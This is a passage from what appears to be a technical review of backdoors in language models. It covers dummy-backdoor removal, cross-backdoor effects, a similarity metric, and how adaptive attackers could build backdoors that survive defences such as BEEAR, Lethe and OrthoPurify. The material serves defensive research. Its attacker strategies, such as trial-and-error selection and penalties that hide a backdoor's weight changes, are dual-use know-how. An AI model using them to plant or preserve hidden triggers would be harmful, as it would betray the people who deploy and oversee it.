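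where $h_\ell(x)$ is the hidden state of the prompt's last token.

Each model contained two backdoors, both meant to unlock harmful answers. The six triggers were two made-up strings, two writing styles and two sentence patterns. In the middle and later layers, the cosine similarities were again 0.8 to 1.0 between triggers of the same type and 0.6 to 0.8 between triggers of different types.

These values make it plausible that removing one backdoor would weaken another, but they don't guarantee it. Suppose two triggers cause shifts with a similarity of 0.7, and a defender completely cancels the direction of the first shift. If the second shift has length 1, a part of length $\sqrt{1-0.7^2}\approx0.71$ remains at right angles to the cancelled direction. Whether this part can still set off the backdoor depends on the model.

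The similarity could also come from the answers rather than the backdoors. Both triggers lead to a harmful answer, and the last token's hidden state, from which the model begins its answer, may mostly reflect what the model is about to write. Iwahana and colleagues raised this problem and ran two checks on Llama 3.1 8B, using the two made-up strings as triggers.

The two triggers produced clearly different answers on only 4 of 99 prompts. For example, when asked for a script that creates fake social media accounts, the model described one in prose with one trigger and wrote code with the other. The shifts were still similar on these four prompts, especially in the middle and later layers. However, the description and the script both comply with the request, so the similarity could still come from the model's switch from refusing to complying.

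The other check compared the triggers with an ordinary jailbreak, a string of text optimised to make the model comply without changing its weights. On 16 prompts, all three methods produced nearly the same answer. The two backdoor triggers' shifts were more similar to each other than to the jailbreak's. This is better evidence that the backdoors share something beyond their output. But the same training run planted both backdoors, which may have led the model to reuse one mechanism. An attacker's backdoor and one that a defender adds later might have less in common.

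### The dummy-backdoor defence

Iwahana and colleagues use this similarity to remove backdoors whose triggers they don't know. For a finished model that may contain a backdoor, their defence has three steps:

1. The defender picks a trigger, such as the made-up word "BadMagic", and writes 200 harmful requests that contain it, each paired with a harmful answer.
2. The defender fine-tunes the model on these pairs, along with harmful requests that lack the trigger and are paired with refusals. The model now has a dummy backdoor that responds to "BadMagic".
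3. The defender fine-tunes the model again on 200 requests that contain "BadMagic", this time paired with refusals.

The last step directly disables only the dummy backdoor. The defender hopes the unknown backdoor relies on enough of the same mechanism to stop working too. The procedure took less than nine minutes on one GPU.

This may work because the defender's backdoor overlaps with the original one. Before the defender planted anything, the Llama 3.1 8B model with the random-string backdoor answered 33% of harmful requests containing "BadMagic", compared with 5% of those without a trigger, so its backdoor evidently responded to more than one odd string. The models with style and sentence-pattern backdoors barely reacted to "BadMagic", yet the defence worked on them as well, so the overlap can't be only in how a model recognises strange words.

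To test several unknown triggers at once, the researchers planted a random string, Shakespearean style and a sentence pattern in the same model, all with harmful answers as the target. They mixed the dummy examples into the same training run. The table gives the share of harmful requests that the model did not refuse, before and after they removed the dummy.

| Trigger | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B | Mistral 7B |
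|---|---|---|---|
| Random string | 82.83% to 0% | 71.72% to 0% | 63.64% to 2.02% |
| Shakespearean style | 95.96% to 3.03% | 89.90% to 4.04% | 87.88% to 2.02% |
| Sentence pattern | 65.66% to 0% | 56.57% to 0% | 60.61% to 1.01% |
| No trigger | 14.14% to 0% | 42.42% to 0% | 23.23% to 1.01% |

One dummy backdoor disabled all three unknown backdoors in every model without lowering the models' usefulness scores. Using several triggers for one target therefore did not protect the backdoors from this defence.

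The bottom row makes the result a little less impressive. Before removal, the Qwen model answered 42% of harmful requests with no trigger, so the sentence pattern added only 14 points. Some of the improvement must come from restoring ordinary refusals, which may be easier than removing a backdoor. Extra backdoors may also make an attack easier to notice, since the same model answered 7% to 10% of harmful requests without a trigger when it had the dummy and only one unknown backdoor.

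### A dummy with the wrong target

The defence did much worse when the dummy and the unknown backdoor had different targets. In this test, the unknown backdoor unlocked harmful answers as before, but the dummy made the model begin its answers to harmless requests with "You are stupid". The table compares this with the earlier test, which used the same two triggers and the same kind of training.

| Model | Dummy unlocks harmful answers | Dummy makes the model insult the user |
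|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.77% to 1.01% | 79.80% to 61.62% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.82% to 2.02% | 82.83% to 48.48% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.81% to 1.01% | 82.83% to 83.84% |

In all three models, removal cut the dummy's own success rate to 2% or less. A defender who could measure only the dummy would have thought removal had worked. The drop to 48% in Qwen is substantial, but the model's usefulness score also fell, from 5.26 to 4.26, so general damage to the model may explain part of the drop to 48%.

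The defence worked against the insult when the dummy and the unknown backdoor both produced it, cutting the unknown backdoor's success rate to 3% or less in Mistral. It also worked when both backdoors made a model give wrong answers to maths problems. Llama's accuracy with the unknown trigger rose from 2.0% to 70.5%, close to its accuracy without a trigger.

Iwahana and colleagues suggest that backdoors with different targets share few internal mechanisms. Another possible reason is that the two backdoors act on different requests. The dummy backdoor produced insults in reply to harmless requests, so the removal step probably never included a harmful request containing the dummy trigger. Testing a dummy that produced insults in reply to harmful requests would help distinguish these explanations.

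*Backdoor Collapse* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2025) reports that a dummy backdoor can work even when its target differs from the attacker's. The paper's defence, Locphylax, plants two backdoors that make the model say "What can I say", and trains the model so that prompts with either planted trigger have similar hidden states at the final layer. Lin and colleagues found that the defender's phrase tended to replace the attacker's output, which in one example was "Aha" at the start of each answer. The attacker's unknown trigger then also produced "What can I say", so retraining the model to answer normally could correct its response to both the planted triggers and the attacker's.

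Locphylax reduced the average attack success rate to 4.41% across three types of text trigger and three models. Plain fine-tuning on clean examples left the rate at 41% in Mistral and about 90% in both Llama and Qwen. Locphylax also worked on two models that Rando and Tramèr had backdoored to give harmful answers.

One possible reason for the difference is that Lin and colleagues gave their defender a clean part of the training data, so the prompts used in the repair resembled those the attacker had poisoned. They also planted two backdoors instead of one and deliberately made the hidden states of the two more similar.

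Their result is less informative about BEEAR. In their plots, the attacker's and defender's triggered prompts clustered together in the final layer, but prompts that lead to the same answer should look alike there anyway. They found no simple pattern at layer 17, and BEEAR usually works at an even earlier layer.

### Eight backdoors, removed one at a time

Bouger and colleagues ran the largest test of backdoors with different targets. They put eight backdoors in each model, in four pairs:

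| Kind of target | The two backdoors |
|---|---|
| Language | Continue in French, continue in German |
| Sentiment | Describe something positive, describe something negative |
| Letter case | Write only in capitals, write only in lower case |
| Fixed sentence | "MY NAME IS BOB", "MY NAME IS ALICE" |

Every trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words. The six models came from the Llama 3, Qwen3 and Gaperon families and had one to eight billion parameters. The Gaperon models already had French and German backdoors from pre-training, so the researchers added only the other six backdoors to them. Some of the smaller models learned the letter-case backdoors poorly.

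The researchers then removed one backdoor at a time, always starting from the model with all eight. They trained it on ordinary web text in which 1% of the passages contained the chosen trigger, followed by the passage's normal continuation. This taught the model to ignore that trigger. As a control, they trained another copy on the same kind of text without triggers. All the backdoors still worked in the control, so any wider effect of a removal did not come from forgetting. On three standard tests, most of the repaired models scored within about a point of the control. The largest gap was 2.1 points in the repaired model's favor, in the smallest Llama model.

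Removing one backdoor often disabled others. In Llama 3.1 8B, removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors disabled the French one, but removing the "Bob" backdoor barely affected it. Most of these effects were mutual. In the 8-billion-parameter Gaperon model, removing either language backdoor disabled the other and also weakened the lower-case backdoor, which the model had learned at a different stage of training.

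The fixed-sentence backdoors were the exception in every model. In Llama 3.1 8B, their average success rate stayed close to 100% after other kinds of backdoors were removed, but removing a fixed-sentence backdoor did weaken some of the other kinds. Bouger and colleagues suggest that a fixed sentence may depend on a broader or more robust mechanism than a general behaviour such as writing in French, so removing a French backdoor doesn't change enough of the model to disable the fixed sentence. Removing "Bob" also affected "Alice" to a different degree than removing "Alice" affected "Bob".

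All eight triggers were sequences of three odd words, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may have learned to ignore such sequences. That could explain why so many backdoors disappeared together, but not why the fixed-sentence backdoors survived. Their triggers had the same form, so the target behaviour must have made a difference.

They also tried a different form of trigger, ten owl emojis, for the positive-sentiment backdoor. Removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor noticeably weakened the French one. This test covered only one pair, which had no strong connection in the main experiment, so it doesn't show how much the form of the trigger matters.

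Removal also spread further to the other backdoors when more of the passages contained the trigger or when the model learned faster from each one. Weaker repair training might therefore leave a backdoor working that stronger training would disable.

### Activation-shift distance

Bouger and colleagues introduced the Cross Activation Shift Distance (CASD) to explain which backdoors disappear together. CASD measures how closely the changes made by removing one backdoor resemble those needed to remove another.

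To see whether removing the German backdoor should also disable the French one, they run the model on prompts containing the French trigger, before and after each removal. For each attention head and feed-forward block, they measure how far its output at the last token has moved. Averaging over the prompts gives a list of numbers, one per component. They make one list for the German removal and another for the French backdoor's own removal, and add up the absolute differences between them:

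$$\text{CASD}^{k}_{b',b}=\big\lVert\,\bar d^{\,k}_{b'}(D_b)-d_{\text{ref}}(b)\,\big\rVert_1$$

- $b$ is the backdoor of interest (French) and $b'$ is the one that the defender removes (German).
- $D_b$ is the set of prompts containing the trigger for $b$.
- $\bar d^{\,k}_{b'}(D_b)$ is the list of changes after $k$ steps of removing $b'$.
- $d_{\text{ref}}(b)$ is the list of changes at the end of removing $b$ itself.

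For example, suppose a model has only three components and the French removal changes them by 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the German removal changes them by 0.4, 0.1 and 0.3, its distance from the French removal is 0.2. If the "Bob" removal changes them by 0.1, 0 and 0.1, its distance from the French removal is 0.8.

Small distances were associated with successful removal. The rank correlation between distance and remaining success rate was between 0.87 and 0.95 in the Llama and Qwen models, and about 0.7 in the Gaperon models. The relation looked like a threshold. In Llama 3.1 8B, the French backdoor kept working until the distance fell to around 300, when its success rate dropped sharply. For "Bob", no other removal brought the distance low enough.

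The correlation is weaker evidence of a cause than it looks. If removing the German backdoor also disables the French one, the model stops preparing a French answer, and its components change much as they would if the French backdoor had been removed directly. The distance will then be small whatever caused the French backdoor to fail. CASD also compares only the sizes of the changes, so a component that moves by 0.4 in opposite directions after two removals adds nothing to the distance.

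A defender can't use CASD on an unknown backdoor either, because the calculation requires a completed removal to compare against and prompts containing the backdoor's trigger.

### When the planted backdoor disappears and the original stays

*Backdoor in the Loop* (Xu, Hua and Xiao, 2026) gives a clear example of two backdoors with different targets. The first was in a retriever, a model that chooses documents for an AI agent to read when answering a question, and made it return unhelpful documents. As a defence, the researchers planted a second backdoor, which made the retriever return a single chosen document, and then trained the retriever to ignore the second backdoor's trigger. In a check on 512 training examples, the planted backdoor's success rate rose to 100% after planting and fell to zero after this training.

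The original backdoor still worked. On one set of questions, the agent's answers scored about 56 out of 100 without the trigger. With the original trigger, they scored 28.1 before the repair and 26.0 after it. The removal method was designed for image tasks, and a retriever ranks documents instead of writing text, so a better-adapted version might have succeeded. Even so, a defender can't take the disappearance of a planted backdoor as proof that the original is gone.

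Knowing the original trigger may not be enough to remove a backdoor if the defender trains on the wrong requests. In *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, one comparison method inserts the known trigger into general instructions and trains the model to answer them normally. This cut the success rates of the backdoors that cause insults and needless refusals to 1% or less. But the backdoor that inserts a secret key into code still worked on 84% to 91.5% of triggered coding requests. It acts only when the user asks for code, so the training probably activated it too rarely to remove it.

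### What this predicts for BEEAR and LAT

BEEAR and targeted LAT also depend on the defender's description of bad behaviour, although they do not plant a dummy backdoor. BEEAR's search minimises the loss on "Sure" minus the loss on a refusal, and this score shows which other backdoors it might find.

Suppose a model has three independent backdoors: one unlocks harmful answers, one switches the language to French, and one makes code insecure. The table uses invented losses to show how BEEAR might score the shift from each backdoor when the defender has described only harmful answers.

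| Vector added to a harmful request | Loss on "Sure" | Loss on an English refusal | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| Shift for harmful answers | 1 | 6 | −5 |
| Shift for French | 7 | 5 | 2 |
| Shift for insecure code | 6 | 1 | 5 |

The search would find the shift for harmful answers first. The French shift also scores better than no perturbation, because a refusal in French makes the English refusal less likely. BEEAR might therefore find the French backdoor in a later round, although a vector that encourages compliance could score better and be found instead. The insecure-code shift has no effect on requests that don't ask for code, so it wouldn't improve the score that guides the search.

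The backdoor version of targeted LAT looks for perturbations that favour a particular harmful answer over a particular harmless one. A switch to French makes both English answers less likely, so it may hardly change their relative likelihood. The untargeted LAT of Casper and colleagues needs no description of the bad behaviour, so it could in principle find the French backdoor. It would still need to be run on coding requests to find the insecure-code backdoor.

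Training against one target could still weaken backdoors with other targets, as it did in many of Bouger and colleagues' models. The fixed sentences and the failed insult dummy show that a defender can't count on this. Repeating the search for each suspected behaviour would cover more backdoors, but each search needs suitable requests and examples of good and bad answers. Iwahana and colleagues point out that a model that writes free text has essentially unlimited possible targets.

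These predictions are inferences from the methods' formulas and from tests of other defences. Nobody seems to have run BEEAR or LAT on a model containing backdoors with different targets. A researcher could test the predictions directly by planting one backdoor for harmful answers and another for insecure code in the same model, giving the defender examples of harmful answers only, and measuring both backdoors after the repair. Training another copy of the backdoored model on the same refusals, but without any perturbation, would show how much of the change came from the search for perturbations.

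## Backdoors trained by an attacker who expects the defence

An adaptive backdoor is designed to survive a defence its maker knows. Zeng and colleagues published BEEAR's code with their paper, so an attacker can study and run the defence before planting a backdoor. Most of the backdoors in the tests described so far aren't adaptive. Their makers wanted to get past text filters or ordinary safety training, or just needed a working backdoor to experiment on.

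### What the attacker knows and controls

An attacker can know a defence in more or less detail. With BEEAR, they might know only the general method, which alternates between searching for a universal perturbation and training the model against it. Or they might also know the defender's example requests and answers, or the exact settings, such as which layer the defender perturbs.

Cryptographers usually assume that an opponent knows everything about a system except a short secret key, because designs leak and keys are easy to change. BEEAR has little that could serve as a key. Zeng and colleagues took their harmful requests from AdvBench, a public collection. A defender could keep the layer secret, but layers 9 to 12 worked most reliably in the tests, so an attacker could prepare for all four. The defender also draws a random subset of requests for each search, but a universal perturbation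 should work whichever requests the defender draws.

In the dummy-backdoor defence, the defender chooses the dummy's trigger and can keep it secret. Iwahana and colleagues argue that adapting to this defence is difficult. The attacker doesn't control the removal, and a defender who downloads a finished model plants the dummy only after the attacker has released the model. But an attacker can rehearse by planting and removing dummies with many different triggers in their own copy. If the backdoor survives most rehearsals, keeping the defender's trigger secret won't help much. Iwahana and colleagues suggest that an attacker might aim for trigger shifts unlike the dummy's, but they leave testing this to future work.

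What the attacker controls matters as much as what they know.

| Attacker | Controls | Ways to adapt |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest annotator or data supplier | Some or all of the training data | Choosing the trigger, the target behaviour and the poisoned examples |
| Training provider, or someone who uploads a finished model | The whole training run and the final weights | All of the above, plus shaping the weights or hidden states directly and testing the finished model against the defence |

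An attacker who controls the whole training run can test the backdoor against the expected defence on the exact model they will release. An attacker who only supplies data can test it on a practice model, but can't be sure that the victim's training will turn out the same way. BEEAR's threat model allows for both kinds of attacker.

The published adaptive tests of other removal methods all assume the stronger attacker. *Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) gives a cloud host, a hired contractor and an outside laboratory as examples. *Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) lets the attacker run all of the fine-tuning but change only the adapter, a small component that passes image features to the language model. The stated reason is that a user could compare everything else with the published weights.

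### Three nested problems

An attacker who wants the best possible backdoor against BEEAR has to solve a problem with two others inside it:

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{Attacker:}\quad & \max_{\theta_a}\ S(\theta')\\
\text{Defender's training:}\quad & \theta'\approx\arg\min_{\theta}\ R\big(\theta,\delta^{*}(\theta)\big),\ \text{starting from}\ \theta_a\\
\text{Defender's search:}\quad & \delta^{*}(\theta)\approx\arg\min_{\delta}\ A(\theta,\delta)
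\end{aligned}$$

- $\theta_a$ stands for the weights that the attacker delivers, which must behave normally without the trigger.
- $\theta'$ stands for the weights after the repair, and $S(\theta')$ is the attack success rate that remains.
- $R$ is the loss that BEEAR's training minimises, which is low when the model refuses under the perturbation and stays useful without it.
- $A$ is the loss that guides the search, which is low when the perturbation $\delta$ makes the model comply.

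A small change to $\theta_a$ alters the first perturbation the defender finds, which alters the first round of training, which alters the next perturbation, and so on until the defender stops. To calculate exactly whether the change helps, the attacker would have to trace its effect through every step of every search and every round of training.

The attacker can influence the repaired model only because the repair starts from $\theta_a$. If only one set of weights minimised $R$ and the defender always found it, the repair would produce the same model whether or not the original had a backdoor. But $R$ covers only a few hundred prompts, none containing the trigger. Many different sets of weights do well on those prompts, and some of them still have the backdoor. A short repair probably ends near its starting point, so an attacker can hope to choose a $\theta_a$ from which the repair leads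 to weights that still have the backdoor.

Zeng and colleagues consider this kind of attack difficult. They write that a principled adaptive attack may need to optimise over several levels at once, and that efficient ways to do so for large language models are "underexplored".

### Approximate solutions may be enough

An exact solution may well be out of reach for the attacker, but BEEAR doesn't solve its own two-level problem exactly either. An exact training step would account for how the best perturbation changes with the weights, whereas BEEAR holds the perturbation fixed during that step. This approximation still removes many backdoors, so it's hard to rule out that an attacker could find a similarly useful one.

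The attacker also doesn't need the best possible backdoor, because one that still works on 30% of triggered prompts after the repair would be useful if they can send several requests.

Trial and error may also be enough. At BEEAR's six minutes per run, an attacker with a suitable server could test roughly 240 candidate backdoors a day and release one that survives. If each candidate independently had a 10% chance of surviving, the chance that at least one of 20 survived would be $1-0.9^{20}$, or about 88%. A backdoor that survived the attacker's run might still fail against the defender's, which would use different random draws, but the attacker could repeat the test a few times before choosing.

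Published results suggest that the effectiveness of defences varies enough to give an attacker something to select from. In the *Lethe* experiments, BEEAR cut the success rate of a trigger spread over several turns of conversation from 38% to 8.5% in Llama 2, but only from 75% to 26% in a distilled version of DeepSeek-R1. Results for the layer-smoothing defence CROW varied even more in Chen and colleagues' tests of their later defence, ProtoPurify. On an emotion-naming task, two-part backdoors still worked 4.5% of the time in Llama 3 8B after CROW was applied, and 96.9% of the time in Mistral 7B. CROW also reduced the Llama model's accuracy from 93.8% to 51.1%.

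The attackers in these tests weren't trying to evade BEEAR or CROW. Neither were those in Iwahana and colleagues' tests, where the Shakespearean backdoor still worked on more than half of the requests after BEEAR. An adaptive attacker could reuse whichever design did best, so results like these give a rough minimum for what such an attacker could achieve on the same models, with the defence run in the same way.

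A better argument for BEEAR is that the defender searches again after each round of training, so the backdoor has to escape many searches, each on a slightly different model. A later search may find a backdoor designed to escape the first. An attacker can more easily predict a defence that analyses the weights once and makes a single edit.

### More disjoint trajectories

Zeng and colleagues suggest that a backdoor with "more disjoint trajectories" might evade BEEAR. The trigger in such a backdoor moves different prompts along different paths through the hidden states. They doubt that this would work reliably, and their doubt is reasonable. The attacker needs the model to misbehave on prompts outside the training data, and a model that has learned many separate paths has less to generalise from than a model that has learned one. A backdoor with 20 paths might work well on the attacker's own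 examples and poorly on new ones.

An attacker might need only one path, rather than many, if it avoids the hidden states behind ordinary misbehaviour, as in Easley and Farquhar's design. Disjoint paths would help less against targeted LAT, which computes a separate perturbation for each prompt, and an attacker would have more reason to make the trigger shift the hidden states by more than the defender's limit.

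### Compensating for the defence in advance

Researchers have run adaptive tests on at least three other removal methods. All three work on the model's weights instead of perturbing its hidden states, so the results are only indirect evidence about BEEAR and LAT. Each simulated attacker used a simple countermeasure aimed at the defence's main step, and none tried to solve a nested problem.

ProtoPurify shrinks the parts of a suspect model's weights that match a pattern shared by many simulated backdoors. In the adaptive test, the attacker enlarges the matching parts before delivering the model, so that more of the signal remains after the defender shrinks it. Chen and colleagues tested attackers with and without access to the defender's exact pattern.

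Strong amplification cut accuracy to 48.3% for a two-part backdoor on the emotion task, and even stronger amplification made the output incoherent. Each cell in the table gives the success rate before and after ProtoPurify for a milder version, averaged over four kinds of backdoor in Llama 3 8B.

| Backdoor | Naming emotions | Judging film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% to 9.7% | 98.3% to 9.8% |
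| Adaptive, attacker estimates the pattern | 73.5% to 8.6% | 86.9% to 11.1% |
| Adaptive, attacker has the exact pattern | 82.9% to 7.8% | 94.3% to 8.0% |

The adaptive backdoors did about as well as the ordinary ones after the repair, and worse before it. For example, the attacker's amplification cut the success rate of a topic-triggered backdoor from 98.8% to 26.3% before any defence was applied. Attackers with the exact pattern also ended up with slightly lower success rates than attackers who had to guess it. Better information shouldn't hurt a competent attacker, so the attackers' countermeasure probably used that information poorly.

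The attack probably failed because ProtoPurify shrinks the matching parts by more than the attacker can enlarge them. The defence works best when it shrinks them to a tenth of their size or less. If the attacker makes a part 50% larger beforehand, shrinking it to a tenth leaves 15% of its original size instead of 10%. To cancel the defence, the attacker would have to make the part ten times as large, and the model breaks long before that. If the defender deletes the part entirely, enlarging it makes no difference. Avoiding the pattern seems more promising for an attacker than amplifying it, but Chen and colleagues' adaptive test didn't cover avoidance.

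Lethe, by mostly the same researchers, dilutes a backdoor instead of cutting it out. The defender trains a clean model on a small part of the training data and merges its weights with those of the suspect model. The defender also adds neutral definitions of a prompt's keywords, to draw attention away from any trigger. The adaptive attacker also trains a clean model and subtracts its weights from those of the backdoored model before delivery, hoping to cancel out the clean weights the defender will merge in.

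Chen and colleagues tried this with a two-part trigger on the emotion task.

| Model | Ordinary backdoor, no defence | Adaptive backdoor, no defence | Adaptive backdoor after Lethe |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 74.9% | 96.4% | 13.1% |
| GPT-J | 98.9% | 87.1% | 9.9% |
| Llama | 99.7% | 70.7% | 8.6% |
| Llama 2 | 100% | 100% | 15.3% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (distilled) | 100% | 100% | 10.6% |

On Llama, the defence reduced the adaptive backdoor's rate from 70.7% to 8.59%. The paper's text overstates this drop by giving the starting rate as 99.70%, which is the rate for the ordinary backdoor.

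After Lethe, the ordinary version of this backdoor had a success rate of 3.5% in GPT-2 XL, 3.1% in Llama 2 and 1.2% in DeepSeek-R1. The adaptive version's rate was roughly four to nine times as high. The repaired models were also 1.6 to 3.7 percentage points less accurate in the adaptive test, so ordinary mistakes could explain some of the difference, but probably not most of it. Lethe still prevented most of the attacks, but this very simple countermeasure helped the attacker.

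### Hiding the backdoor among ordinary changes

Yang and colleagues' defence, OrthoPurify, is for models that describe images or answer questions about them. The backdoors it targets are triggered by something in the image, such as a small patch of noise, and make the model output a fixed phrase.

The defender trains a fresh copy of the public weights for a few steps on 64 clean examples. This shows roughly which directions the weights move in when a model learns the task without a backdoor. The defender then compares the ten largest directions of change in each weight matrix of the suspect model with these clean directions. In Yang and colleagues' analysis, most were within 30° of the clean directions, but at least one was more than 70° away, and removing such directions disabled the backdoor. By default, the defender removes any direction more than 50° from the clean ones. This reduced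 the success rates of six ordinary attacks to zero across two models and two tasks.

The adaptive attacker penalises any weight change during training that falls outside the honest directions. If the penalty works, the backdoor's direction moves closer to the honest ones and falls below the defender's threshold. The table shows success rates at different penalty strengths for a patch trigger in one image-captioning model.

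| Strength of the penalty | No defence | 50° threshold (default) | 30° threshold | 20° threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Weakest tried | 97.7% | 95.3% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Moderate | 99.2% | 95.3% | 25.0% | 0% |
| Strongest that left the backdoor working | 93.8% | 91.4% | 10.9% | 0% |
| Slightly stronger | 5.5% | 0.8% | 0% | 0% |

At the default setting, the adaptive backdoor survived almost intact. Even the weakest penalty was enough, and it didn't make the captions worse. The attacker only had to add one term to the training objective, without nested optimisation.

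Yang and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the attack fails, because a defender who lowers the threshold to 20° removes the backdoor at every penalty strength. Strengthening the penalty further doesn't help, since the backdoor then stops working even without the defence. This is good evidence against this particular penalty, but the defender lowered the threshold in response to the attack. A real defender would see a model that behaves normally and would have no obvious reason to change the default threshold.

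Yang and colleagues propose that defenders use the lowest threshold that keeps the model useful, which they can do without detecting an attack. The loss of usefulness seems modest. Across the five penalty strengths that left the backdoor working, the 20° threshold changed the caption score by between +5.4 and −8.5 points, from starting scores of about 118 to 125. However, they tested models without a backdoor only at the default threshold, and even at that setting one model's score on answering questions about images fell from 71.0 to 66.9. Defenders who routinely used 20° would need to know how it affects clean models.

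Another test used an attacker who tries to push the backdoor out of the ten largest directions, the only ones the defender checks. The attacker penalised those directions during training, which shrank the largest change in one layer by 63%, but the backdoor stayed in the top ten. OrthoPurify reduced the attack's success rate to zero at four of the five penalty strengths and to 7.6% at the other. The penalty shrank all of the large directions together, including the ones the model needed for its task, instead of singling out the backdoor.

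### The trade-off, and who measured it

A trade-off could explain several of these failures. A backdoor has to change the model's answers, so it must leave some difference in the weights and hidden states that a defender can act on. An attacker can make this difference smaller or closer to normal, but past some point it becomes too weak to change the answers. Making it larger may damage the rest of the model.

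The evidence doesn't show that every attacker faces this trade-off. In the Lethe test, the adaptive backdoors in Llama 2 and DeepSeek-R1 worked 100% of the time before the defence and didn't reduce accuracy, yet they survived the defence better than ordinary ones. The attacker facing OrthoPurify's default threshold hid the backdoor with almost no loss of performance. Bailey and colleagues found in 2024 that a model's hidden states can take quite different forms while its behaviour stays the same, though performance fell somewhat on a complex task.

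Where the trade-off does appear, its position depends on the attack. In the OrthoPurify test, making the penalty about 4% stronger cut the backdoor's success rate from 93.8% to 5.5%. This sudden drop could reflect a real limit on how well a backdoor can be hidden, or instability in training with this penalty. Repeating the training several times at each strength would help distinguish the two. Even if the limit is real for this penalty, a different one might hide the backdoor equally well and do less harm.

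A more basic weakness of all three tests is that the people who designed the defence also designed the attack. They know the defence well, but they have little reason to keep looking once their first few attacks fail. A simple attack that succeeds shows a real problem with the defence, but if it fails, a better one might still succeed. Amplifying a signal that the defender is about to delete was unlikely to be the best attack.

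Lethe's measured performance can depend heavily on who runs the test. In the *Lethe* paper, no adaptive backdoor kept a success rate above 15.3%. When Chen and colleagues used Lethe as a baseline for ProtoPurify, an ordinary one-word backdoor on duplicate-question detection still worked 85.8% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 82.9% in Mistral 7B. The models and task were different, and researchers often tune a rival method less carefully than their own, so the later figures may understate Lethe's performance. But these success rates are far higher than any in the original adaptive test, even though this attacker did not try to evade Lethe.

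### What a fair test would include

A fair adaptive test of BEEAR or LAT would need to give the attacker a realistic chance and make the result easy to interpret. It should have at least these features:

- **Full knowledge.** The attacker gets the code, the default settings and data like the defender's. If the defender keeps something secret, such as the layer, the researchers should say what it is and how many possible values it has.
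- **A motivated attacker.** Someone other than the defence's authors designs the attacks, tries several different ideas and reports how much computing they used. Choosing the best of many ordinary backdoors should be one of the ideas, since it's cheap and needs no new theory.
- **A defence fixed in advance.** The defender chooses the layer, the perturbation limit and the stopping rule without seeing triggered prompts. If the defender may change them after an attack succeeds, the attacker should get another turn too.
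- **Matched comparisons.** An ordinary backdoor with the same trigger, target behaviour and initial success rate shows how much the adaptation helped. Plain retraining on safe answers shows how much of the repair came from the perturbations, and a clean model put through the same defence shows what the defence costs when there was nothing to remove.
- **Complete results.** The researchers report success rates with and without the trigger, and usefulness, both before and after the repair. They repeat the training and give the worst case as well as the average, because an attacker can choose which model to release. ProtoPurify's average of 8.0% on film reviews when the attacker had the exact pattern, for example, includes one backdoor that still worked 14.2% of the time.

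Researchers who planted the backdoor can also find out why a defence failed, which a real defender can't. They can compare each perturbation the search finds with the shift the trigger causes. If the search never comes close to that shift, a wider search or more starting points might help. If it finds the shift and the backdoor still survives, the problem is in the training, and searching harder would make little difference.

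## Removed backdoors and backdoors that are only suppressed

Nearly all the success rates so far come from tests run immediately after a repair. A backdoor that is inactive then could become active later if the model's owner continues training it or an attacker tries other triggers. A repair removes a backdoor if it leaves nothing behind that would make the backdoor easier to bring back, and only suppresses it if the backdoor's mechanism stays in the weights.

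Nobody can tell directly from a large model's weights whether a backdoor has been removed or only suppressed, but four tests can help. Each compares the repaired model with a clean one, meaning a similar model that never had the backdoor.

| Test | Sign that the backdoor remains | Why the test needs a clean model |
|---|---|---|
| Original trigger | The target behaviour still appears | Odd strings can make any model misbehave occasionally |
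| Variants of the trigger | An altered trigger works where the original fails | An altered input can fool a model that has no backdoor |
| Further training on harmless data | The backdoor returns, although the data contains no triggers | Harmless training can weaken refusals in any model |
| Brief retraining on a few triggered examples | The model learns the target behaviour faster than the clean model does | Given enough examples, any model learns the backdoor |

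A model that passes all four tests has probably lost its backdoor, though they cover only the variants and training data that someone thought to try.

### Why a low success rate cannot decide

Suppose a model misbehaves whenever the score $s=az-b$ is above zero. Here $z$ is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, $a$ is the strength of the trigger's signal, and $b$ is the model's resistance to misbehaving. The table uses invented numbers.

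| Model | $a$ | $b$ | Score with the trigger | Score with the trigger if later training lowers $b$ by 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored | 6 | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Suppressed | 6 | 7 | −1 | 1 |
| Removed | 0 | 4 | −4 | −2 |

The last two models both have an attack success rate of zero. After a little more training, the suppressed one misbehaves again.

The training losses in BEEAR and LAT don't distinguish between the two kinds of repair. The loss falls when the model refuses under a perturbation, and training can achieve this by either lowering $a$ or raising $b$. Both methods also train on ordinary examples, which discourage a general rise in $b$ because it would make the model refuse harmless requests. But training could still raise $b$ for harmful requests alone.

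The success rate can also be low because the trigger now does something else. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, planted backdoors in agents built on Qwen3-8B that could delete files or transfer money. They trained each agent to write a phrase such as "Magic location detected!" when the trigger appeared, so they could measure recognition and action separately. They then planted a dummy backdoor with a different trigger and action, which alone disabled about 56% of the original backdoors. In some of the other cases, the original trigger began to set off the dummy's action, so a defender who measured only the original action would have recorded a success rate near zero even though the trigger still controlled the agent.

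Training the agents to ignore the dummy's trigger then disabled nearly all the remaining original backdoors. Huang and colleagues examined one repaired agent with a method that estimates which words each hidden state makes more likely. The agent behaved normally, but traces of the original trigger's recognition phrase remained in its middle layers. An agent can recognise an unusual network address without being any closer to transferring money, so these traces don't prove that the backdoor could return. Only retraining would show whether they make it easier for an attacker to restore the backdoor.

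### Image classifiers that regained their backdoors

The retraining test has a longer history in image classification. In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024; not the group behind CROW) repaired backdoored classifiers with five existing methods, then retrained each one for five passes over 1,000 images. Only a few of these images contained the trigger, fewer than 1% of the number in the original attack.

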